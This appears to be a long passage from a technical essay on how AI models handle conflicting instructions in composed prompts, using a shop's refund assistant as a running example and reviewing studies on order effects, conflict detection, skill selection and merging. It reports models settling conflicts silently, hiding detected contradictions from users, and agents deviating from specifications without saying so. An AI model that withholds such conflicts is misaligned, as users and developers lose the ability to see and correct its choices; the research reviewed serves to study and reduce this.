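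The difficulty of the rules also affects which order works best. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave models seven or nine compatible constraints and ranked the constraints by how often models failed to meet them. Most models did better when the hardest constraints came first. With seven constraints, Llama 3 8B satisfied 61% of them in hard-to-easy order and 53% in easy-to-hard order.

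The gain was uneven across constraint types. Compliance rose from 28% to 67% for the constraint on the reply's language but only from 28% to 30% for length limits, the hardest type, and it fell for rules about the start and end of the reply. Order mattered much more when a simulated user introduced the constraints one per turn, with overall compliance rising from 44% to 71%. The models are old and mostly small, and GPT-4o mini was the only proprietary one.

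Kutomanov proposes measuring how many rules a model can handle before its accuracy falls below a set level. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are equally simple and can't conflict. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Rules in real prompts are rarely that simple, so these numbers don't give a limit for a support assistant.

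These results matter for diagnosing conflicts. Suppose the shop's assistant has 80 rules and pays a refund without a supervisor's approval. It may have followed the tool description over the template, or it may have missed the template's rule among the other 79. The vendor can remove the conflicting line from the tool description and rerun the request. If the assistant still skips the approval, that line wasn't the only cause, and reordering the two fragments is unlikely to be enough.

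### Finding a passage in a long text

An instruction can't win a conflict if the model overlooks it. Early research found that models often missed passages in the middle of long prompts, but recent models miss them much less often. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps were often larger in other languages.

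Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, where a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Position hardly affected the models' accuracy in this mode, and the researchers call thinking models nearly immune to position bias.

That finding does not carry over to conflicting instructions, because each question had one correct answer and reasoning helped the model find it wherever it was. The shop's prompt contains two refund windows, and a model can find both without knowing which to apply. Reasoning could even strengthen an order effect. A model that has learned OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions prevails might apply it more consistently if it thinks first.

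Reasoning may help models resolve some conflicts. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. On 25 of them, the version without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the documents. Thinking should therefore be most useful when the prompt gives the model some basis for choosing, such as a date or a stated priority. Zhang and colleagues' results with priority tags are consistent with this, since GPT-5.4 did far better on their coding tasks with reasoning on.

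The model will probably find the passage in most composed prompts. Eliav also tested recall of facts about a fictional universe, using up to 512,000 tokens. All five models answered at least 98% of questions correctly at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens, in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to 38% when the facts were in plain text, but stayed between 82% and 87% in the other three formats. The Claude Code session that Anthropic describes starts with 7,850 tokens, far below the lengths at which recall failed.

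### What OpenAI's guides advise

The advice on placement in OpenAI's prompting guides concerns quality and cost, and it doesn't imply that early or late instructions carry more weight. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to keep the beginning of a conversation unchanged when they change settings between responses. If an application edits an earlier developer message, the interface discards the model's saved reasoning, which can lower the quality of later answers. An unchanged beginning also allows caching, in which the provider reuses its work on text it has already processed.

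The guides for earlier models fit the evidence on conflict and instruction count. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 recommends checking for conflicting instructions, so that conflicts are removed rather than left for order to resolve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that short prompts stating the desired outcome usually work better than long descriptions of a process. A prompt with fewer rules gives the model fewer to drop, though the experiments by Eliav and by Jaroslawicz and colleagues varied only the number of rules and didn't compare prompts that state outcomes with prompts that describe processes.

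Keeping the beginning of the prompt unchanged can create a conflict. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 while a customer is chatting, the vendor has a reason to add the new rule at the end and leave the earlier message alone. The prompt then contains both windows, and the assistant answers correctly only if it treats the later one as a replacement. The vendor can write that the 14-day rule replaces the 30-day one, so that the model doesn't have to rely on position alone. The vendor should still test the result, because in *Same evidence, different judgments* an explicit instruction about which source to trust did not remove the effect of order.

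## Whether the model reports the conflict

On day 20, the model may tell the customer with the kettle only whether the shop will refund the money, and not that the shop's instructions disagree. A model can do three things with a conflict. *Detecting* it means registering that no output can satisfy all the instructions. *Resolving* it means producing an output anyway, usually one that follows one side. *Disclosing* it means telling someone that the conflict exists.

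A model can detect a conflict, resolve it, or report it without doing the other two. It might note both the 14-day refund policy and the 30-day setting in its reasoning, then write a vague reply that decides nothing. It might refuse the refund under the 14-day policy without comparing it with the 30-day setting. If the template ends every message with a note that policies may vary, the customer gets a warning even when the model has detected nothing. Settling a conflict without telling anyone it existed is called *silent arbitration*.

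### Detecting a conflict when asked

ConInstruct, a benchmark that He and colleagues released in November 2025, is built from 100 simple writing requests. GPT-4o expanded each request with constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote new constraints that contradicted them. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Two annotators corrected the material, and a third removed whatever was still unreasonable.

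To test detection, the researchers added one contradictory constraint to the end of a request and asked the model whether the request contained a conflict. They tested nine types of conflict separately, each time mixing 70 to 100 conflicting requests with the same 100 conflict-free ones.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real conflicts that it finds:

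F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A model that always answered "yes" would have perfect recall but only about 50% precision, for an F1 of about 67%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, so it could barely tell the two kinds of request apart.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%. The two models made different kinds of mistakes, as their results for contradictory keyword rules show:

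| Model | Conflicts found (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 8 | 92.3% | 96% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 26 | 79.4% | 100% | 88.5% |

The false-alarm counts, 8 and 26, are inferred from the published F1 scores. They are the only counts that fit each model's scores on all nine types. Claude missed almost no conflicts but reported one in about a quarter of the requests that had none.

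Most of the stronger models were better at detecting conflicts between two constraints of the same type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on those and 74.6% on mixed pairs, such as a banned word inside a required phrase. The two refund windows resemble a same-type pair. The conflict between the approval rule and the tool description is probably harder to detect, because it depends on the facts of the case. ConInstruct has no conflicts that depend on the facts of a case.

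### Answering without a warning

He and colleagues also gave six models requests with one to six conflicts and simply let them respond. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and resolved the conflict openly in 9%.

A model can detect conflicts without reporting them. When asked, Qwen2.5-32B recognized nearly every request with more than two conflicts, but it almost never mentioned a conflict in its ordinary replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of replies when there were one or two, and in 64% when there were five or six. A model can therefore easily fail to mention a single contradiction in an otherwise sensible prompt.

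The models may never have compared the constraints when asked for an email, because only the detection question included an instruction to look for contradictions. This gap therefore doesn't prove that they noticed the conflicts and didn't report them. The rates also depend on which model classifies the replies. GPT-4o judged that 72% of a sample of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies acknowledged no conflict, while Gemini 2.5 Pro put the figure at 54%.

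### What happens when the prompt asks for disclosure

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to report conflicts. A prompt tested by He and colleagues asked models to check for contradictory constraints and to stop and ask for clarification if they found any.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with the prompt |
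|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

No model asked a needless question without the prompt, but with it, needless questions could easily outnumber useful ones, because most requests to a working product probably contain no conflict. If 50 out of 1,000 requests contained one, GPT-4o would ask about 48 of those conflicts, but it would also ask a needless question on 380 of the other 950 requests, or about eight needless questions for each useful one.

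These models are old, and newer ones may be more selective. A false alarm would also be less disruptive if the prompt asked the model to answer and add a short note instead of stopping. But models may not follow such a request reliably. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports from contradictory documents. Telling them to present both sides helped only modestly, and stronger wording did not reliably help. The test involved conflicting evidence, so it is only indirect evidence about conflicting instructions.

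### Two personas with equal authority

*Silent Arbitration*, released in November 2026, examines broader instructions about whose interests or values a model should represent. One of its eight persona pairs is a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. The five models tested, all small or mid-sized, were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

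When the researchers asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies. In ordinary tasks, the models said that the personas could not both be satisfied in only 22% of replies. They mentioned some tension in another 36% and none in the remaining 42%.

Part of the difference may come from the design. The direct question concerns the personas in general, but a particular task may allow the model to follow both. The prompts also told the model to answer as a single person, which discourages it from stepping out of character to comment on its instructions. Finally, a language model assigned the acknowledgment labels, and they varied with which model was the judge.

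The study also classified how the models resolved the conflict. One persona dominated 45% of replies, 30% were compromises, 23% presented the two views separately, and 2% were refusals. On a five-point scale of which persona each reply favored, 35% of the apparent compromises leaned to one side. A second judge put that share at 54%. For the buyer and seller, 62% of compromises leaned towards the buyer and 7% towards the seller.

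An apparent compromise can therefore hide the model's choice to follow one instruction over another. If the shop's assistant offered store credit on day 20, the shop would keep the money, as the 14-day policy requires. The customer might see the credit as a compromise and would not learn that another rule promised a refund.

Models more often presented separate views when the prompt introduced two named personas, and more often followed only one when the prompt merged their traits without naming them. The form of the replies changed 8.8 times as much between these framings as between simple paraphrases. Software that combines several fragments into one smooth passage might also make a conflict harder to see in the reply, though the study did not test this.

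### Agents that act without explanation

Models report conflicts even less often when they act through tools. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 52 scenarios in which a user's saved preferences contradicted a skill. In one scenario, the saved preferences named an old server for deploying software, while the skill required a new one. The basic prompt did not rank the two sources.

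Of 1,383 runs, 5.1% included a mention of the conflict or a reason for the model's choice, 5.9% stopped with a question, and the remaining 89% included no disclosure. Of the 887 runs in which a model resolved the conflict with a tool call, 98.8% contained no text besides the call. Pandey used a keyword rule to classify the replies that did contain text, so the 89% may include some acknowledgments that the rule missed because of their wording.

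An agent could still explain itself after the tool returns a result, but for a refund, that would be too late to prevent the payment. Agents also rarely name the skill they followed (see the next section).

Laddha and colleagues found even fewer warnings in their much larger experiment. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, between 0.14% and 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. These figures exclude replies that stopped to ask a question. The gpt-oss models often took no action, but mostly because they were asking for missing content, which does not disclose a conflict.

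Some replies described both the conflict and how the model would resolve it. Given five incompatible instructions about retraining a model, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five and wrote that it would follow the user's because it was the most immediate and explicit. A developer who disagreed with that choice could at least see what to change.

### Evidence from newer models

The best evidence on more recent frontier models concerns related problems, not conflicts between two instructions. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) first checked that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B could each usually answer a set of factual questions correctly. They then gave the models documents that contradicted the correct answers.

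In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the replies flagged the contradiction. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen flagged it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user, which is direct evidence that models can detect a contradiction without telling the user. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes flagged the contradiction and still gave the document's wrong answer.

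When Luo and colleagues moved to realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Refund windows of 14 and 30 days are both plausible, so neither would look wrong on its own. But the shop's prompt contains both numbers, and comparing them may be easier than comparing a document with something the model learned in training.

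Models also differ greatly in how often they ask for clarification. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested models on requests that conflicted mildly with values developers commonly train into them, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude Opus 4.7 sought clarification on 60% of the requests and Llama 3.3 70B on 42%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.7-Max did so on at most 5%. A vendor that switches models may therefore change how often its customers get a clarifying question, even if it keeps the same prompt.

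### Who should hear about it

Pandey argues that reporting a conflict is better than staying silent, whichever source the model follows, because a person who doesn't know about the conflict can't correct the result. The argument is especially strong for composed prompts, because there may be no one who has read all the fragments together before the model receives them.

In ConInstruct, the person who receives the warning also wrote the request and can easily fix it. But if the shop's assistant asks a customer which refund window applies, the customer has no authority to decide and an obvious reason to choose 30 days. Explaining the conflict could also reveal internal instructions that the shop wants to keep private.

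Those objections apply to showing customers the prompt, but they don't justify misleading customers. The assistant shouldn't claim that the shop's policy clearly rules out a refund when its instructions conflict. Without revealing anything about the prompt, it can truthfully say that it can't confirm whether the order qualifies and that a member of staff will decide.

In automated runs, a question about a conflict may go unanswered for hours. If the assistant processes a batch of refund requests overnight, for example, nobody may reply until morning. If another program reads the output, an extra sentence about the conflict could break the format that program expects, so the warning needs its own field or a separate log.

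### Four ways to handle the refund

| Response | What the assistant does on day 20 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | Explains that the shop's rules give two different windows | The customer can't correct the rules |
| Log for the developer | Makes a decision and records the conflict | The decision may still be wrong |
| Stop | Leaves the whole case to a member of staff | False alarms create delays and extra work |
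| Take the reversible option | Holds the payment, records the date of the request and continues with everything else | The customer has to wait |

Telling the user about the conflict works best when the user can change the instructions. If the support manager is testing the assistant, it should name both refund windows and say where each came from, but that would be a poor reply to a customer.

A log can reach people who can fix the prompt, but only if the model detects the conflict and writes it down. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), a specification asked two coding agents to use signal strengths between 7 and 50. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the threshold for detection, while Codex kept it at 7. Neither flagged that the instruction was open to interpretation. The paper recommends requiring agents to report every deviation from a specification. For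 refunds, the vendor could add a required field to the payment tool in which the model lists any conflicting rules. An agent that writes only tool calls would then have a place to report the conflict, though it could still leave the field empty.

Stopping is the safest response if a wrong action would have serious consequences and someone is available to take over. Stopping makes little sense when instructions conflict over a greeting, because the assistant can pick one and log the choice. In an overnight batch, the software should set aside the case with the conflict and process the rest.

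Pandey favors the restrictive instruction when one source forbids an irreversible action and another requires it, because someone can usually take a postponed action later. This reasoning applies to refunds, but a flat refusal is harder to reverse than it looks, because the customer may give up. Waiting can also harm the customer if day 30 passes before anyone reads the case, so the assistant should record when the customer first asked.

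A general priority rule can undo this caution. In Pandey's basic setup, gpt-oss-20b acted in 28% of cases where saved preferences forbade an action that a skill required. After Pandey added a sentence that gave skills absolute precedence but did not mention safety or permissions, it acted in 90%. Its requests for the user to settle a conflict fell from 31 to 11 across all types of conflict. If the shop's vendor wrote that tool descriptions always take precedence, perhaps to settle conflicts over formatting, the assistant might start issuing refunds without a supervisor's approval.

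In the kettle case, the best choice is to hold the payment, tell the customer that a person will decide, and log both refund windows for the vendor and the shop. The payment system should enforce the hold because the assistant may not detect the conflict.

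## When two instruction files cover the same job

Developers install skills from many sources, so a coding agent often has two for the same job. A team may share a skill for writing commit messages, the notes that describe each change to its code, while a developer on the team keeps a personal one. The two files might disagree only about the first line of the message, so a careful writer could follow nearly all the rules in both, but agents often follow one file and drop the other's rules.

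### How an agent chooses a skill

The model sees only an installed skill's name and description until it opens the skill. According to the implementation guide from Agent Skills, the project behind the file format, most agents let the model choose which skill to use instead of matching keywords in software. Users can also pick a skill themselves, usually by typing a slash and its name.

The model has to choose between two similar skills based on their descriptions, without reading the rules in either. Claude Code lists at most 1,536 characters of description for each skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Once the model opens a skill, the skill's text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. If the model later opens another skill for the same job, the prompt contains the text of both.

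A model can therefore fail to follow a skill's rules because it opened the other file instead, or because it had both files in the prompt and ignored one. Better descriptions can help only in the first case, by making the model more likely to open the right file.

### Opening one file instead of the other

Yan and colleagues reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills are installed alongside another skill that does the same job. One project, for example, had two skills for handling Word documents. In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, the share was 37%, compared with 19% in other projects. Public repositories rarely show developers' personal skills, so the true figures may be higher. A language model judged which skills did the same job, and its agreement with human raters was fair but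 not strong.

The researchers then ran 312 pairs of real skills in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. Each request stated a goal without naming a skill, and the models handled it with only the installed skill, with a similar skill added, and with an unrelated skill added. For each installed skill, the researchers had already listed the requirements that a competent model would probably not meet without it. They marked a requirement as exclusive if the similar skill did not contain it.

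Adding a similar skill cut the share of runs that used the skill already installed by 19.9 percentage points, from about 70% to 50%. Adding an unrelated skill cut it by only 5.9 points. Task completion did not fall, so a benchmark that measures only completion would show no harm.

Adding the similar skill made models less likely to meet the installed skill's requirements. With the installed skill alone, they met 57.3% of its three main requirements, and adding the similar skill lowered this by 2.6 points. This drop is larger than it looks, because even replacing the installed skill entirely would have lowered compliance by just 11 points, to the 46.3% that models met with only the similar skill. Compliance with all the exclusive requirements fell by 5.6 points, while compliance with the shared ones did not change.

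Most of this loss came from runs that never opened the installed skill; runs that used it accounted for only 20%. With both skills available, models used only the similar one in 12.1% of runs and neither in 38.0%. When the installed skill was alone, models left it unused in 30.3% of runs.

Studies of larger skill libraries also find that models often open no skill at all. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills. With the larger libraries, in most failures the model used no skill, and models chose the wrong skill mainly when descriptions were broad and overlapped. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely restored skill loading. In *SkillCoach* (2026), choices got worse at about 26 distracting skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash but only at about 194 for another model.

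In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of helpful skills to 202 skills, and the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, attributes 14 of those points to which skill the model selected and 7 to the larger context. The interval for the 7 points runs from −13 to 25, so the larger context may have done no harm. The review also warns that the drop is a poor estimate of what usually happens, because Song and Wei studied only cases where every original skill had helped.

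### What affects the choice, and whether the user hears of it

Yan and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two skills by adding one character to the front of the similar skill's name. Reversing the order changed use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points, while the new name itself raised it by 4.4 points.

The source of the similar skill mattered more. The models used a plugin skill with the same name as the installed skill in only 2.9% of runs. A personal skill, which replaces the project's skill in the list, reduced use of the installed skill by 35.0 percentage points.

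In ordinary use, models may see fewer skill descriptions than they did in the experiment. Claude Code also limits the total length of the skill list, and the researchers raised this limit so that both descriptions would fit. Under the default limit, 95.8% of the lists for Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two. The main effect also occurred in OpenAI's Codex, where adding a similar skill reduced three OpenAI models' use of the installed one by 18.2 points across 193 pairs, compared with 20.1 points for the same pairs in Claude Code.

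Users would seldom learn about the switch from the agent. The similar skill replaced the installed one in 113 runs, and the final reply named the skill used in only one of them (0.9%). No reply mentioned that another suitable skill existed or asked the user to choose. In the earlier "checkpoint" example, the model completed the task without naming any skill.

### A guard at the first read

The agent's software can still intervene when the model first tries to open a skill. In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent had not changed any file by that point.

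Which skill the model opens first also predicts how many of the exclusive requirements it misses. In 79 combinations of a model and a pair of skills, the model opened different skills first in two runs that differed only in the list order and the extra character. The share of exclusive requirements met was 9.4 points lower in the runs where the model opened the similar skill first.

Yan and colleagues' guard is a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. If the model tries to read the similar skill before the installed one, the hook blocks the attempt and shows the model a message to use the installed skill. The message does not mention any of that skill's requirements. The hook continues to block the similar skill once the model is using the installed one.

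The researchers tested the hook on 187 combinations in which the model had opened the similar skill first in the main experiment. When the hook blocked that skill, the model switched to the installed skill in 96% of cases. Compliance with the exclusive requirements rose by 9.1 points across all runs, and by 17.8 points in cases where the model tried to open the similar skill first both with and without the hook. Task completion did not clearly change.

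The hook enforces an earlier decision about which skill to use. It also discards every rule in the blocked file, including the compatible ones. This is acceptable if the blocked skill is an unwanted duplicate. But if a release manager needs the lines from one commit-message skill and a support team needs the lines from the other, the agent has to read both.

### One commit message, two sets of rules

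Razmara and colleagues tested what happens when a model has both files. Their benchmark, SkillClash, covers 16 kinds of text, such as commit messages, bug reports and SQL queries, with two skills for each. Every skill has six rules and a sample text that follows them. The researchers put both files in the system prompt and told the model to follow every rule that applied. A program checked each rule separately.

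The rules are of four kinds, as the two commit-message skills show:

| Kind of rule | Conventional skill | Ticket-first skill |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory: no output can satisfy both | Start the first line with a type, such as "feat:" or "fix:" | Start the first line with the ticket number |
| Shared: both files require the same thing | Include a "Tested:" line | Include a "Tested:" line |
| Entangled: both can hold if the writer arranges the text with care | Put "Signed-off-by:" on the last line | End with a "Refs:" line |
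| Exclusive: nothing in the other file affects it | Include "Why:", "Risk:" and "BREAKING CHANGE:" lines | Use at least two bullet points, and include "Component:" and "Rollback:" lines |

Only the contradictory rules require a choice, so in each test the researchers named one skill as primary, and its version of those rules should prevail. When the conventional skill is primary, a correct message follows all ten achievable rules: the six in that skill, the ticket-first skill's three exclusive rules, and the ticket-first skill's "Refs:" line. The researchers ran every pair twice so that each skill was primary once.

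The request was for a commit message about adding pagination to an audit log, with a ticket number, an author and a component. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote a first line with the ticket number, then bullet points and the "Component:", "Rollback:", "Tested:" and "Refs:" lines. The message follows the ticket-first skill completely. The model left out the "Why:", "Risk:", "BREAKING CHANGE:" and "Signed-off-by:" lines, though the message had room for all four. It made the same choice whichever file came first.

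This is a *takeover*, an output that follows all the rules found only in one file and none of the rules found only in the other. A reader who knew only the ticket-first format would find nothing wrong with the message.

When Qwen3-4B received a single file that combined the two skills, it followed all ten rules. It began the message with "feat:", included every line that either skill required, and put "Refs:" just above a final "Signed-off-by:" line. The model could therefore write the message that both authors wanted.

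### How often takeover happens

Razmara and colleagues tested seven models, from small open ones to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. The models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but 61% to 62% when a second skill for the same job was also loaded. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

The contradictory rules cannot explain the drop. An ideal output would follow all six of the primary skill's rules and five of the other skill's, or 11 of 12 (92%). If a model follows only one file, its output satisfies all six of that file's rules and only the shared rule from the other, or 7 of 12 (58%). All seven models scored close to 58%.

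Between 45% and 78% of outputs were takeovers, depending on the model, and the two strongest models were no better than the small ones. Every daily status update from every model was a takeover, but no model exceeded 19% on SQL queries, because the two sets of rules applied to different parts of the query and the models could blend them.

The order of the two files often affected which one a model followed, but some models usually followed the first and others the second. The first file prevailed in 77% of takeovers on GPT-4.1 and 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and 3% on Phi-4-mini. Position had little effect on which skill Claude Code opened, but it had a large effect on which one these models followed after loading both. A developer who puts the more important file first could make it less likely to prevail by switching models.

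### What the worked examples do

The worked examples caused most of the takeovers. When the researchers removed them from both files, the takeover rate across six models fell from 45–78% to 7–41%.

They then left the example in only one file. On five of six models, whichever file had the example prevailed in most takeovers. The exception, Phi-4-mini, followed the second file almost regardless of where the example was. Across all six models and both load orders, the file with the example prevailed in 67% to 93% of takeovers.

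Merging the two files without changing their text hardly reduced the takeover rate. It was still 34% to 73%, so having two separate files was not the main problem. But when both files ended with the same example, one that followed the rules of both, the rate fell to between 1% and 15%. The models then followed 90% to 96% of the achievable rules, even though the two files still contradicted each other about the first line.

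### Comparing the repairs

The table shows how well several repairs worked on the small Qwen3-4B and on GPT-4.1. An output is fully correct if it follows all ten achievable rules.

| Repair | Qwen3-4B: takeover | Qwen3-4B: fully correct | GPT-4.1: takeover | GPT-4.1: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% | 77% | 1% |
| Say which skill has priority | 74% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Tell the model to apply both | 46% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
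| Put both sets of rules in one plain list, with a priority line | 16% | 7% | 5% | 30% |
| End each file with an example that follows both | 6% | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Use one file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 87% | 0% | 94% |

A priority statement settles only which of the two contradictory rules applies, and most of the dropped rules contradict nothing. The statement also told the models to follow all the other rules in both files, but the models continued to drop them.

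The "apply both" instruction described the skills as complementary, not as alternatives. It ended takeovers on Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1, which then followed 88% to 89% of the achievable rules. Few of their outputs were fully correct, because both models still often failed on the rules that interact. They satisfied both entangled rules in 38% and 32% of outputs, respectively, and followed the primary skill's version of the contradictory rule in 59% and 73%.

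Asking a model to write with one skill and then revise with the other was less useful. The seven models followed only 53% to 67% of the achievable rules this way, while an output that follows the primary skill and ignores every rule found only in the other scores 60%.

The plain list had to leave out the original worked examples, because putting them back raised the takeover rate to between 32% and 55%. By contrast, adding one example that followed both skills raised the share of fully correct outputs on GPT-4.1 from 30% to 89%, close to the result for Claude's complete merged file. Software can build the list without a model, so only the example requires a strong model.

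Claude's merged files were the only repair that worked almost perfectly on all seven models, which followed 96% to 99% of the achievable rules. Each file ended with one example that followed both skills. Removing the example lowered the open models' scores by 9 to 25 points, but lowered the two strongest models' scores by only about 2.

### Who writes the merged file

The model that writes the merged file matters more than the model that reads it. Qwen3-4B followed 79% of the achievable rules when it merged the skills itself, 92% when GPT-4.1 merged them, and 98% when Claude Opus 5.5 did. A team can therefore pay for a strong model once to merge the files, then use a cheaper model to follow the result.

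Much of the difference comes from whether the example is correct. In Claude's files, 30 of 32 examples followed every achievable rule, compared with 17 in GPT-4.1's files and none in Mistral-7B's. Across all the merged files, a correct example raised the share of achievable rules followed by 12 to 17 points, while an incorrect one added little or nothing. A correct example from a weaker model helped as much as one from Claude, so a team should check the example against every rule before using it.

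Razmara and colleagues also tried a more structured merge, in which the model first labels each pair of rules that interact, then combines those pairs and copies the remaining rules unchanged. Claude labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly. The other models got between 2 and 39 right and reported interactions that did not exist. For them, the structured merge was no better than simply asking them to combine the files, and sometimes much worse.

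False alarms also caused trouble in *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that sorts interactions between skills into conflicts, competing preferences and duplicates before merging the files. When the tool compared every possible pair of rules, it found 55 of 60 known conflicts but reported 24 false ones. When it compared only the most likely pairs, it found 50 and reported nine false ones. In a separate coding test, the version that compared every pair preserved 72% of the original requirements, while the selective version preserved 90%. A tool that reports a false conflict may weaken or delete a useful rule to resolve it.

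Merging becomes more valuable as the files get longer. Huang and colleagues gave a model programming tasks with four skills. As they increased the total number of rules from 20 to 140, the model's success rate fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with separate files, but only from 82.5% to 70.8% with a merged file. The skills were artificial, and the result doesn't separate the effects of conflict from those of having too many rules.

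A merged file also needs maintenance. If the support team changes its "Refs:" line, the merged file will still contain the old line until someone repeats the merge, and the worked example will need correcting too.

### Why compatible rules disappear

The ticket-first skill's rules don't prohibit a "Why:" line, but its worked example is a finished commit message without one, so a model that copies the example will leave the line out. The two files' rules are mostly compatible, but each file's example breaks some of the other file's rules.

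Models can also give examples more weight than explicit instructions. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer in a certain way, then inserted earlier replies in which the assistant had answered differently. When the required answer was a fixed word or phrase, only six models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three such replies. Reasoning before answering reduced the problem, raising GPT-5.2's average compliance from 57% to 92% on tasks that required full replies, such as translation.

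*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B an explicit instruction about what a word meant and found that a single sentence using the word differently could reverse the instruction's effect.

Examples explain only part of the problem. Razmara and colleagues removed the examples and then all the contradictory and entangled rules, so the paired files had nothing to reconcile. Four of six models still followed both files' exclusive rules in full 24 to 33 points less often than their results with one file would predict. Qwen3-235B did so 48% of the time instead of the expected 80%. Redundant instructions may also do harm. In Huang and colleagues' coding test, they lowered the success rate from 82.3% to 75.8%.

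The models may be treating two files for one job as alternatives. Razmara and colleagues changed the internal activations of three small models to favor the file that had lost. This reversed the outcome in 38% to 49% of takeovers, but no more than 13% of the altered outputs followed both files.

Takeover may be less severe with real skills and newer models. The SkillClash files are artificial, and none of the seven models tested on them is a current frontier model. Razmara and colleagues also analyzed Yan and colleagues' published runs, in which Claude Code met the installed skill's exclusive requirements about 8 percentage points less often when it used both skills than when it used that skill alone. The comparison is not randomized, since the model chose which skills to use.

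Opus 5, the newest model in those runs, often read both skills, and opening the similar one first did not measurably reduce its compliance with the installed skill's exclusive requirements. But the guard still improved its compliance by 12.8 points in the runs where it opened the similar skill first.

### Examples in other composed prompts

Templates and tenant settings often contain worked examples as well as rules. Suppose the support vendor's template requires a case number and ends with a sample reply that includes one. The shop's own guidance requires a sentence about its repair service and ends with a sample reply that has no case number. One message can easily meet both requirements, but the assistant may copy the shop's sample and leave out the case number. Checking the rules for contradictions would not reveal this problem, but testing replies against each rule separately would.

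The vendor could replace both samples with one that contains the case number and the repair sentence. Shops have different settings, so each would need its own sample, and the vendor would have to update it whenever the shop changed its guidance. Nobody has tested this fix on a support assistant, but SkillClash includes replies to support requests, where takeovers occurred on every model.

Most fragments do not compete in this way. An unrelated skill did not reduce compliance in SkillClash, and the SQL rules rarely displaced one another because they applied to different parts of the query. The vendor should therefore first check for fragments that each describe or show what a whole reply should look like.

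## Retrieved policies and tool descriptions as instructions

The shop's 14-day returns policy reaches the assistant as a search result, like product pages and old emails. The assistant can use most search results as information, for example by quoting a kettle's capacity from its product page. But the legal department wrote the policy to decide whether customers get their money back, and wants the assistant to follow it even though it arrives as data.

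Tool descriptions similarly serve as both information and instructions. The line "call issue_refund whenever a customer asks for money back" describes what a function is for, but it is also a command to use it.

### Data or instructions

If the assistant treats everything it retrieves as data, it can tell a customer that the shop has a 14-day policy, and it may even apply the policy when no instruction covers the case. But when the policy conflicts with an instruction, the assistant follows the instruction, however recent or official the policy is. The manager's 30-day setting is an instruction, so the assistant refunds the kettle on day 20.

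A model trained to resist planted text by ignoring instructions in tool outputs might also disregard a genuine policy that a search tool returns.

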